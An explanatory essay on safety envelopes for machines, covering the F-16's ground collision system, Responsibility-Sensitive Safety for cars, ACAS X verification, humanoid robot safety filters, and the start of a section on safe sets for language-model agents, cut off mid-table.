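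By 2012 two of these hybrid computers existed, and one had passed its first safety tests. Fitting them to Taiwan's fleet has taken far longer. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea, and Taiwan's air force wrote to ask the US Air Force's chief of staff for faster progress. Whether the system would have saved the aircraft depends on why it crashed. The United States released new flight control software for testing in July and began delivering the modification kits in batches. Taiwan's defence ministry had planned to finish the work in 2026 but now expects to finish at the end of 2028, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

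## Safe distances when other vehicles also move

Auto GCAS only has to predict the motion of its own aircraft, because terrain does not move. On a motorway, other drivers may brake, swerve or change lanes at any moment, so a safe set for traffic has to include assumptions about what they will do.

The most cautious assumption, used in the pursuit game, is that the other vehicle does the worst it can. Under this assumption, nowhere on a busy road is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car surrounded by other cars, which could do nothing to prevent a crash if its neighbours steered into it. This situation arises on every motorway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it could not drive on those roads.

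The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a crash. Their model, **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

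They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours, and assumed that society would demand one per billion hours of machines. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software could mean repeating all of that driving.

### The following distance, term by term

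Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the leader suddenly brakes. The follower takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. To be safe, it must have started far enough back to stop behind the leader:

*d* = *v*₂*ρ* + ½*cρ*² + (*v*₂ + *cρ*)²/(2*b*₂) − *v*₁²/(2*b*₁)

Here *v*₁ is the leader's speed and *v*₂ the follower's. The follower's response time is *ρ*, and *c* is the most it may accelerate during that time. The leader brakes at *b*₁ at most, and the follower is sure to brake at *b*₂ or more. (If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.)

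With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 8 m/s² by the leader and 4 m/s² by the follower, the terms are:

| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₂*ρ* | Travel at 30 m/s during the response | 30 m |
| ½*cρ*² | Extra travel from accelerating during the response | 1 m |
| (*v*₂ + *cρ*)²/(2*b*₂) | The follower's braking distance from 32 m/s | 128 m |
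| −*v*₁²/(2*b*₁) | The leader's braking distance, which the follower can also use | −56 m |
| *d* | Minimum safe distance | 103 m |

If the follower is sure to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 85 m and the safe distance to 60 m.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, which is enough as long as the follower brakes less hard than the leader. In that case, once the follower is faster, it keeps closing the gap until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

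When the gap falls below *d*, the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. For *ρ* seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *c*. It must then brake at *b*₂ or more until it stops or the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Every dangerous episode therefore begins at a safe distance and ends without a collision, so by induction the follower never hits the leader. The argument resembles the one for a Simplex system, with the proper response as the backup manoeuvre.

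A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when both distances are too short. An autonomous car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. Each additional car adds one more calculation, whereas in a reachability grid it would multiply the number of cells. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the model as more about breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked than about how to drive safely.

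### Physics gives the form and policy gives the numbers

As with the car and the wall, someone has to choose the numbers that go into the formula. The follower cannot know how good the leader's brakes are, so *b*₁ is the hardest braking that the follower has to allow for, which may be less than the leader can physically manage. Changing one assumption at a time in the 60 m example gives:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
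|---|---|
| None | 60 m |
| The follower responds in 0.5 s | 39 m |
| The leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 71 m |
| The follower is sure of only 4 m/s² | 103 m |
| The leader may stop instantly | 116 m |

If the leader brakes harder than *b*₁, the proof no longer applies. Suppose a follower keeps 60 m back because it assumes the leader will brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower could hit it at nearly 12 m/s. Raising *b*₁ covers more cases but lengthens every gap. At the extreme, the car would treat everything ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

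Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values, with different ones for robots and humans and for dry roads and ice. They treat pedestrians the same way. In one example, they assume that a person standing on a residential street takes half a second to respond and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², so cars must be able to stay 50 cm away. The paper mentions that the sprinter Usain Bolt accelerates at about 3 m/s². A person who leapt into the road that fast would exceed the assumed acceleration, and a car that hit them could still have followed the rules.

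These values serve the same purpose as the F-16's 1.5-second limit, but they are harder to set. The F-16's developers could ask test pilots when they would want to pull up, whereas for road traffic someone has to decide what everyone else on the road may reasonably do.

### How standards and regulations set the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering organisation IEEE, addresses part of this task. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that a car could allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable from experience.

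The standard establishes which assumptions developers must consider, and developers then need to choose values for them. IEEE's 2024 companion document, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, offers methods for choosing these values by type of scenario and road. IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, that covers more scenarios and more types of road user.

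UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive a car within its lane, is more specific. The original 2021 text, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, sets the distance to the vehicle ahead as speed multiplied by a time gap. The gap rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which gives a distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. The RSS formula with the 6 m/s² follower gives 29 m at the same speed.

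A time gap implicitly assumes something about how hard the cars brake. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, their braking distances are equal, so the follower needs only the distance it covers before it responds. A gap of 1.6 seconds is therefore enough for a car that brakes as hard as the one ahead and responds within 1.6 seconds. If it responds faster, its brakes can be somewhat weaker.

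These limits were negotiated, and the drafting documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include a Japanese proposal on how well a car must cope when another cuts in, and manufacturers' comments on deceleration thresholds. In 2021 the manufacturers submitted concerns about a proposed performance model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

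Where Regulation 157 sets no numerical limit, its standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do. It also prohibits the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that this rule has no strict metric, and that measuring which collisions a competent driver could prevent is still a research topic. An annex to the regulation contains two mathematical models of such a driver. When researchers applied the models to 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving, the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later.

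In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. The draft described in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) uses the same benchmark as Regulation 157, which requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must show that a system meets this benchmark with a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), simulations, track tests and road trials.

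Reports differ on when the rules take effect. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which reprints the UN story, says about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says January 2027. In October, when officials held the first workshop listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026), they were still working out how to apply the rules.

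### Would the gaps slow traffic down?

Long gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If each car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 2,160 cars an hour with gaps of 45 m (1.5 seconds), about 1,660 with gaps of 60 m, and about 1,000 with gaps of 103 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that motorway drivers often leave much less than 45 m. Longer gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, and the car behind then has to drop back again.

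Automation can recover some of this capacity. A car that responds in half a second needs only 39 m in the same example, which allows about 2,450 cars an hour. But the car must still be able to brake at 6 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

### Blame and harm

A car can follow RSS and still injure someone. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision under RSS.

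RSS assigns blame after a crash and also requires the car to try to prevent one. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake, even though it has right of way. When another driver breaks the rules, the car must swerve or brake to avoid a crash if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

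*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) objects that it is unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules exactly, though it accepts that RSS can help to establish who was responsible for an accident. The no-collision theorem assumes that every driver does follow them, so it doesn't apply to real roads. The guarantee that a car will not be at fault is still useful to courts and manufacturers, but the public can't use it to work out how many people the cars will hit. That number depends on how often other people break the rules, which can only be measured on real roads.

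### What the car cannot see

If a car had to allow for anything that might be hidden, moving at any speed, it could never pull out of a side street with a building on the corner. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles and pedestrians move no faster than certain limits. The guarantee does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van faster than the limit. The limits can vary from place to place, so a regulator could make cars slow down more on streets where children are likely to be present.

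The car ahead can also hide a stationary car, then swerve around it at the last moment. A follower 60 m back, with the same response time and brakes as before, could hit the stationary car at about 26 m/s (94 km/h). The follower must swerve too if it can, but a car beside it may be in the way. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

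Errors in perception cause a similar problem, because the formula relies on measured speeds and distances. If the sensors report a gap of 60 m when it is 50 m, the follower could hit the leader at about 11 m/s even though it obeyed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent systems. If each system missed an object once in about 30,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each system separately then takes far less data than testing the whole car. The calculation works only if the failures are independent, and thick fog could affect both systems at once.

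### Proving advice to pilots safe

Airliners also have to avoid things that move, but their pilots can receive instructions. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the existing collision avoidance system on large aircraft. It gives pilots instructions to change or maintain their vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

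The designers of ACAS X estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, rather than starting from a safe set. They then used a computer to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, where a near collision carried a large penalty and interrupting the pilot carried a small one. The result is a huge table that scores each possible instruction in each situation.

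*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) derives a separate safety condition for each instruction to the pilot. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and another is approaching head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The pilot hears "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", takes five seconds to respond, and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*. The aircraft needs about another 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. In this simplified case, the instruction is safe only if the other aircraft is more than about 11,000 feet away when the pilot hears it.

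The team derived such regions for the general case and proved them correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They described each region in two ways. The first description refers to every future moment, which makes the proof easier. The second is a set of formulas for the region's boundary, which a computer can check with simple arithmetic. They proved the two equivalent, so a quick calculation about the present state is enough to establish safety for the whole encounter.

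The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, the pilot obeys, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer call such restrictions on the other aircraft severe in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. But the restrictions make the problem manageable, and Jeannin and colleagues defend them by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

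### Checking 648 billion table entries

The team then checked the real table's advice against their safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, height, speed, direction and previous advice for which the table stores scores. They counted an entry as a counterexample if its advice was not provably safe but other available advice was.

With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion entries (2.3%) were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they include situations in which no instruction was provably safe. These are percentages of table entries, not flights, and many entries describe encounters that rarely happen.

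In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both carry on, the first will be about 1,000 feet above the second when they pass. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys and levels off, the two aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other vertically, which counts as a near collision. This happened mainly because the table estimated the horizontal timing of the encounter inaccurately. The developers began improving that part of the system.

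Many other counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. It often starts with a mild instruction so as not to disturb the pilot unnecessarily. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore verified a second set of regions in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), in which the first instruction need not be safe forever as long as a later one can still correct it. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

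In one of the remaining cases, a pilot following the table would have kept descending beneath an aircraft that was descending faster. Even the strongest later instruction to descend could not have prevented a near collision, but an immediate instruction to climb would have. The team gave the developers short test encounters based on such cases.

ACAS X's engineers had independently found a "do not climb" fault by simulation, but the proof had the advantage of giving the team a standard for judging every entry. Jeannin and colleagues still describe the comparison as a thorough test and not a verification of ACAS X, because the system also has to interpolate between entries and they did not check the interpolated values.

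### Instructions for pilots, assumptions about drivers

When two aircraft both carry a collision avoidance system, the systems can coordinate their advice so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. This removes much of the guesswork about what the other aircraft will do, though the proofs by Jeannin and colleagues do not cover it. Coordination can still fail, as it did in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the existing system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

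RSS also requires the follower to brake and the leader not to brake too hard. But a human driver ahead receives no such instruction and may not know about RSS. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the safety proof constrains all traffic participants, not only the automated car.

The designers of ACAS X could specify that they expected a pilot to begin responding within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of *g*, and airlines can train their pilots to do so. Nobody can train every driver, cyclist and pedestrian to stay within the limits in a car's software, so engineers have to estimate how people behave, and regulators have to decide how much of that behaviour a car must allow for.

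## Why a few variables were enough and why people agreed on the limits

The F-16's ground collision system compares one predicted path with one terrain profile. The following-distance formula needs a gap, two speeds and a few fixed parameters. A full description of an aircraft or car would need far more variables, and each one multiplies the computation required for an exact answer. Engineers were lucky that they could leave most of them out and that pilots accepted the resulting limits. The reasons a few variables were enough differ from the reasons people agreed on the limits, and some of each don't apply to other machines.

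### A crash is easy to measure

Two bodies collide when the distance between them reaches zero, so that distance shows how close they are to failure. Only their relative position and velocity matter, so several other variables can be left out. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which tests its method on a hopping robot, notes that safety often depends on only some of a machine's variables.

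A few variables are enough even for robots with legs, as long as the danger is a collision. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a four-legged robot and a humanoid dodged an incoming ball using a filter based on the body's position and orientation. Both robots turned as they moved aside so that they didn't have to move as far.

Distance is less useful for a robot that works with its hands. Melonee Wise, a roboticist, told Tech Briefs that mobile robots stay safe by stopping when a person gets too close, whereas the point of a humanoid is to touch things. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. The arm was allowed to push and tilt the neighbouring blocks but not knock them over. A block's angle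 shows whether it has fallen, but predicting a fall also requires knowing how fast the block is tipping and what is touching it.

Engineers need a measurable quantity that shows how far a system is from failure. This quantity does not have to be geometric. For a pan of wax that can fail by getting too hot, it is a single temperature.

### Inner control loops hide the fast parts

When the F-16's ground collision system commands a 5 g pull-up, the flight computer moves the control surfaces many times a second to produce it. These movements settle long before the aircraft's path changes much, so the collision system does not need to account for them.

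Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, work out when this is legitimate. They split the state into slow variables *x* and fast variables *z*:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *z*, *u*)

*ε* d*z*/d*t* = *g*(*z*, *x*, *u*)

Here *u* is the control, and a smaller *ε* means faster inner dynamics. The simplified model replaces *z* with the value it would settle at if *x* and *u* stood still. Its safety carries over to the full machine if:

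- the safety limits involve only *x*
- *z* settles exponentially fast when *x* and *u* stand still
- the controller keeps the simplified model safe with some margin to spare
- *ε* is small enough

They also prove that the certified safe set grows as *ε* shrinks.

A car's brakes show the size of the effect. Suppose braking builds up gradually and reaches about 63% of the requested level after *τ* seconds. For a stop that lasts much longer than *τ*, the distance needed is:

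*v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ* − *aτ*²/2

A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop if the brakes respond instantly, 78 m if the brake lag *τ* is 0.1 seconds and 89 m if it is 0.5 seconds. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, an engineer can leave brake pressure out of the envelope and add a 3 m buffer instead.

de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, give an exact condition for extending a simplified model's safe set to the full machine. The full machine must return to the simplified model's safe behaviour after small disturbances and eventually settle onto it. For some mechanical systems, they show that the topology of the problem makes this impossible. Where the condition holds, it guarantees that a safe region exists around the simplified behaviour, but that region may be small, and a hard push could take the machine outside it.

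### Walking robots

The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, has 29 joints, so describing its motion takes about 70 numbers. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) built a safety filter for the G1 that adjusts only three commands: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The robot's walking controller turns these into joint movements.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tested how much such a simplification costs. Their learned filter, FAITH, controls all 29 joints. They compared it with a filter that treats the robot as a single body that can set its velocity directly. In simulation, the robot had to stay out of protected regions that represented people:

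| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Safe runs, after a push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 21.5% |
| Simple velocity model, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 84.5% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 85.5% |

The simple model was nearly as safe, although it scored 11% lower on the walking task. So a robot with 29 joints can still have a simple envelope for some dangers.

But Zhang and colleagues did not count falling as a failure, because they defined safety as protecting people. If falling counts, the problem needs many more variables. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) counts the G1 as having failed when its body is lower than 0.36 m or tilts by more than about 46 degrees. Height and tilt are enough to identify a fall, but not to determine whether a moving robot can still stop without falling.

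To predict that, Long and colleagues trained networks on different sets of measurements. They tuned each network to approve 95% of the stops that would succeed, then counted how many doomed stops it also approved on unfamiliar motions:

| Measurements available to the network | Doomed stops wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| Direction of gravity relative to the body | 28.5% |
| The same, plus body rotation, legs and waist | 15.3% |
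| All of these, plus the arms | 18.4% |

The best set of inputs contained 51 numbers, far too many for a reachability grid. Adding data about the arms made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned to rely on arm positions that happened to accompany falls in training.

Walking robots also lack a fixed recovery. The F-16 has one, a roll and pull-up, so its system doesn't have to search over possible controls. Factory robot arms have an even simpler recovery, which is to cut the power. A humanoid falls if its motors lose power, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

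Long and colleagues trained a stopping controller instead. It succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 simulated stops. But on the real robot, it failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the hardest of five motions. When a stop looks infeasible, their system switches the motors to a damping mode and lets the robot fall. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, was still reviewing a committee draft of its safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots.

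### Fires and leaks

A dive towards the ground lasts seconds, so the aircraft's weight and the weather hardly change and the system can treat them as constants. A building fire can last for hours, and the heat, remaining fuel and airflow all affect one another. Temperature also varies from place to place, so no short list of numbers describes the whole building.

Chemical leaks pose a further problem because closing a valve does not bring back gas that has already escaped. Engineers can still define an envelope for an earlier stage, such as limits on the tank's pressure and temperature. Those limits protect the tank from bursting, but they do not describe how gas would spread among the people downwind.

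A safety filter can fail even when the danger involves very few variables, if its sensors cannot measure the most important one. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A filter that used an ordinary camera, which cannot measure temperature, failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter also had an infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

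### Failures that a camera has to recognise

Some failures are obvious to a person but very hard to write as a formula. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A conventional model would need to describe the gripper, the soft bag and every sweet inside it.

They instead used a **world model**, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change when the robot acts. They trained it on 1,300 recorded attempts, 150 of which were demonstrations of spilling. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a second network learned to recognise such images. They then ran an approximate reachability analysis inside the world model to find the states from which a spill was unavoidable.

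With a deliberately poor controller, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and three of those four lost only one sweet. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The world model had learned how one kind of bag moves, and the M&M's bags moved differently despite looking similar.

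A learned world model can use many more numbers than the problem requires. In a simpler test, where a car had to avoid an obstacle, three variables described the car's motion completely, but the world model used 544 numbers. The image-based filter avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where an exact controller would have succeeded. A learned filter with access to the three true variables did so from 246. Neither filter had the guarantee that an exact calculation would provide.

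The list can also leave out something essential. An engineer writing a model by hand includes temperature even if no sensor can measure it, and so knows to estimate it. A world model trained only on ordinary images may never represent temperature. Kim and colleagues call such omissions "unknown unknowns".

In the wax experiment, a classifier using ordinary images labelled 87% of cases correctly, but Kim and colleagues estimate that the images contained only 22% of the information needed to tell safe from unsafe. Most cases were safe, so a classifier could label most cases correctly while missing many of the dangerous ones.

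In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could see a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials. Training on the extra sensors helped even when the robot later had only a camera, although the robot became more cautious. Without such help, errors tend to understate the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can produce false predictions in unfamiliar situations, which makes safety estimates too optimistic.

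### Terrain does not adapt to the monitor

Terrain and the laws of motion stay the same when an aircraft has a collision avoidance system, but people change their behavior in response to safety systems. Drivers cut in front of cars that leave longer gaps, and pilots switch off systems that interrupt them too often.

Trained controllers also respond to safety limits. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller to move an object along a line, with the highest rewards outside the permitted region. The controller learned to move the object up to the edge of the safe set and brake there. Braking at the edge is harmless if the boundary is exact, but a learned boundary contains errors.

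Zhang and colleagues froze the filter and trained a new controller through it to see whether that controller would exploit such errors. Safety stayed at 99.98% in this task and at 100% in a simulated driving task. These results are reassuring, but both tasks are much simpler than controlling a humanoid.

### Agreeing on the failure and agreeing on the margin

Nobody involved in flying an F-16 benefits when it hits the ground, and accident records showed that ground collisions cause most of the aircraft's fatalities, so there was little argument about which failure to prevent. Drivers agree just as widely that they don't want to crash, but they disagree about following distance because a longer gap makes one car safer while delaying the traffic behind it. Accident records can show how risk changes with distance, but people still have to decide how much delay to accept to reduce it.

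Measured behaviour can settle a dispute only if people already regard it as good practice. The Air Force set its 1.5-second margin by an accepted method, measuring when test pilots wanted to pull up. Researchers could measure the gaps drivers leave just as easily, but many motorway drivers follow so closely that few regulators would want to make their habits the standard.

The Air Force also owned the aircraft and could make the final decision. It did not need every pilot to accept the same margin. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "norm" mode for most flying and a "min" mode for flying very low, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. This works partly because the pilot who chooses the smaller buffers bears much of the extra risk, whereas a driver who chooses a shorter gap also endangers the people in the car ahead.

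Comfort raises a similar problem. Hobbs and colleagues note that passengers would dislike a car that always braked fully when it intervened, but gentler braking means earlier and more frequent interruptions. Someone has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one crash, and neither physics nor expert practice determines that number.

Disputes are easier to settle when unnecessary interventions do little harm. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts. A lift door that wrongly detects a person causes a short delay, and people can usually take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. The F-16's pull-up is also brief, and under the requirements the pilot must be able to interrupt it, but it can disrupt a mission. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off, so interventions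 had to be rare as well as brief and reversible.

Letting users define failure can avoid some disagreements. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user shows a robot an image of what to avoid, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. This suits a robot with one owner, but two people who share a kitchen and choose different images still have to agree on which to use.

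### When every option injures someone

Outside the envelope, no command is safe, so a filter that looks for the nearest safe command has nothing to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues handle this by giving each state a harm score, which measures how far any part of the robot extends into a protected region. If the robot cannot stay out, FAITH minimises the worst predicted score. After a strong push, the robot stopped balancing and fell away from the protected region. In the runs where every method failed, the average worst score was 0.153 for FAITH, between 0.165 and 0.175 for versions of the simple velocity model, and 0.253 with no filter. The scores varied so much from run to run that the difference between FAITH and the simple model is only weak evidence that FAITH does better.

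The result depends on how the designers defined harm. Suppose the robot must intrude either 12 cm into one person's space or 10 cm into each of two people's. Under FAITH's measure, the second option is less harmful because its deepest intrusion is smaller. Many people would disagree, and equations of motion can't determine which option is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also leaves out impact force and injury severity.

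Responsibility-Sensitive Safety largely avoids ranking injuries, because it requires a car to swerve only when swerving would not cause another crash. This makes the rule easier to accept, but the rule gives no guidance when both staying in lane and swerving would injure someone. A good envelope makes such situations rarer, but they still need a separate rule, and people may disagree about that rule even if they agree that crashes are bad.

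### Is the simplicity an illusion?

The F-16's rule may look simple only because engineers moved the difficult parts elsewhere. Only one of the 20 selected requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for the system contains the rule about the predicted path meeting the terrain. Others prevent the system from activating when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. Hobbs and colleagues say that in practice a single list of state variables rarely contains everything a safety system must consider. The final design may combine equations with operating modes and if-statements.

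The objection is right about the size of the specification, but most of these exceptions are exact conditions that a computer can check, such as whether the airspeed is below a certain figure. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is few enough to test them all, and an inspector can confirm that each exception works.

This reply is weaker for the broadest requirements. One item on the list is "The automatic recovery shall not cause harm to pilot, aircraft, or components", which no single sensor can check. A finite list can also be incomplete. The developers had reason to trust theirs because they had tested the system in thousands of recoveries and fighters fly in a fairly limited range of situations. In the version for light aircraft, the terrain rule still worked, but the exceptions no longer covered everything pilots did, such as practice landings.

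A short inequality can describe a single danger well, provided people can list the situations in which it should not apply.

### Conditions for giving a harm an envelope

The F-16 met nearly all of the following conditions. The first six determine whether engineers can calculate and enforce an envelope, and the rest determine whether people are likely to accept it.

1. **Measurable failure.** Sensors can show whether the failure has happened and how far away it is.
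2. **A short, known list of variables.** The system can measure or reliably estimate whatever determines whether failure is still avoidable. Everything else settles quickly, stays nearly constant or fits within a buffer.
3. **Reliable prediction.** A model stays accurate, within known error bounds, for as long as a recovery takes.
4. **A recovery that works.** From every state in the envelope, a trusted action prevents the failure and ends somewhere acceptable.
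5. **A stable boundary.** The boundary stays valid when people and controllers adapt to it, or they adapt only within limits that the model includes.
6. **Checkable exceptions.** Engineers can list the situations in which the rule should not apply, and the range of use is narrow enough for testing to show whether the list is nearly complete.
7. **Agreement on the failure.** The people affected agree that the outcome is bad and on what counts as an instance of it.
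8. **An accepted way to set the margin.** Accident records, respected practice or an institution with authority can settle how much caution is enough.
9. **Tolerable interventions.** Unneeded interventions are rare or cheap enough that people leave the system on.
10. **A rule for unavoidable harm.** Such cases are very rare, or people accept a way of choosing between the harms.

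## Safe sets built for language models and software agents

Several research groups have tried to build safety envelopes for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for agents, which use a language model to operate software or machines. Like a vehicle's safety envelope, these require a state, a rule for how the state changes, a definition of failure and a fallback.

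Some researchers define failure by what happens in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes ReGuard, a filter that replaces an agent's dangerous commands with safer ones. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm.

Other work defines failure by the text itself. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that adjusts a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents a similar method.

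| | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei | Tran and colleagues | Karnik and Bansal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A text description of the world, encoded as numbers | A few yes-or-no facts | Activations | Activations |
| Dynamics | A simulator | Probabilities estimated from logs | A one-step approximation | The model's own choice of next token |
| Failure | A crash or an overspent budget | An irreversible harmful action | Text like the examples labelled harmful | Text that a classifier rates offensive |
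| Who defined failure | The researchers | The engineers who choose the facts | Whoever labelled the examples | Whoever labelled the classifier's training data |
| Fallback | A learned recovery | Halting | A change to the activations | A change to the activations, or halting |
| Guarantee | None, only test results | A proof that depends on four main assumptions | A proof about the learned boundary | None, only test results |

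### Recovery instead of refusal

Most guardrails for language models block text that resembles harmful examples. ReGuard instead estimates what the text will lead to. Its failure margin measures something in the world, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle or a shopper's budget minus the cost of the cart. ReGuard uses the value from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which is the smallest margin reached when the controller tries to keep the margin as large as possible, but estimates it from the text the agent has received so far.

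Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to estimate this value by trial and error in a simulator. For each command that an agent proposes, the model estimates the smallest margin that would follow if ReGuard took over afterwards. ReGuard lets the command through if the estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the command that has the highest estimate. ReGuard does not use the agent's internal workings, so one filter can protect several different agents.

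In the driving test, the car's full state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent can only steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard receives a written description of the scene, which the language model turns into an array of 370 × 1024 numbers (378,880 in total).

| System choosing the commands | Reached the goal | Failed |
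|---|---|---|
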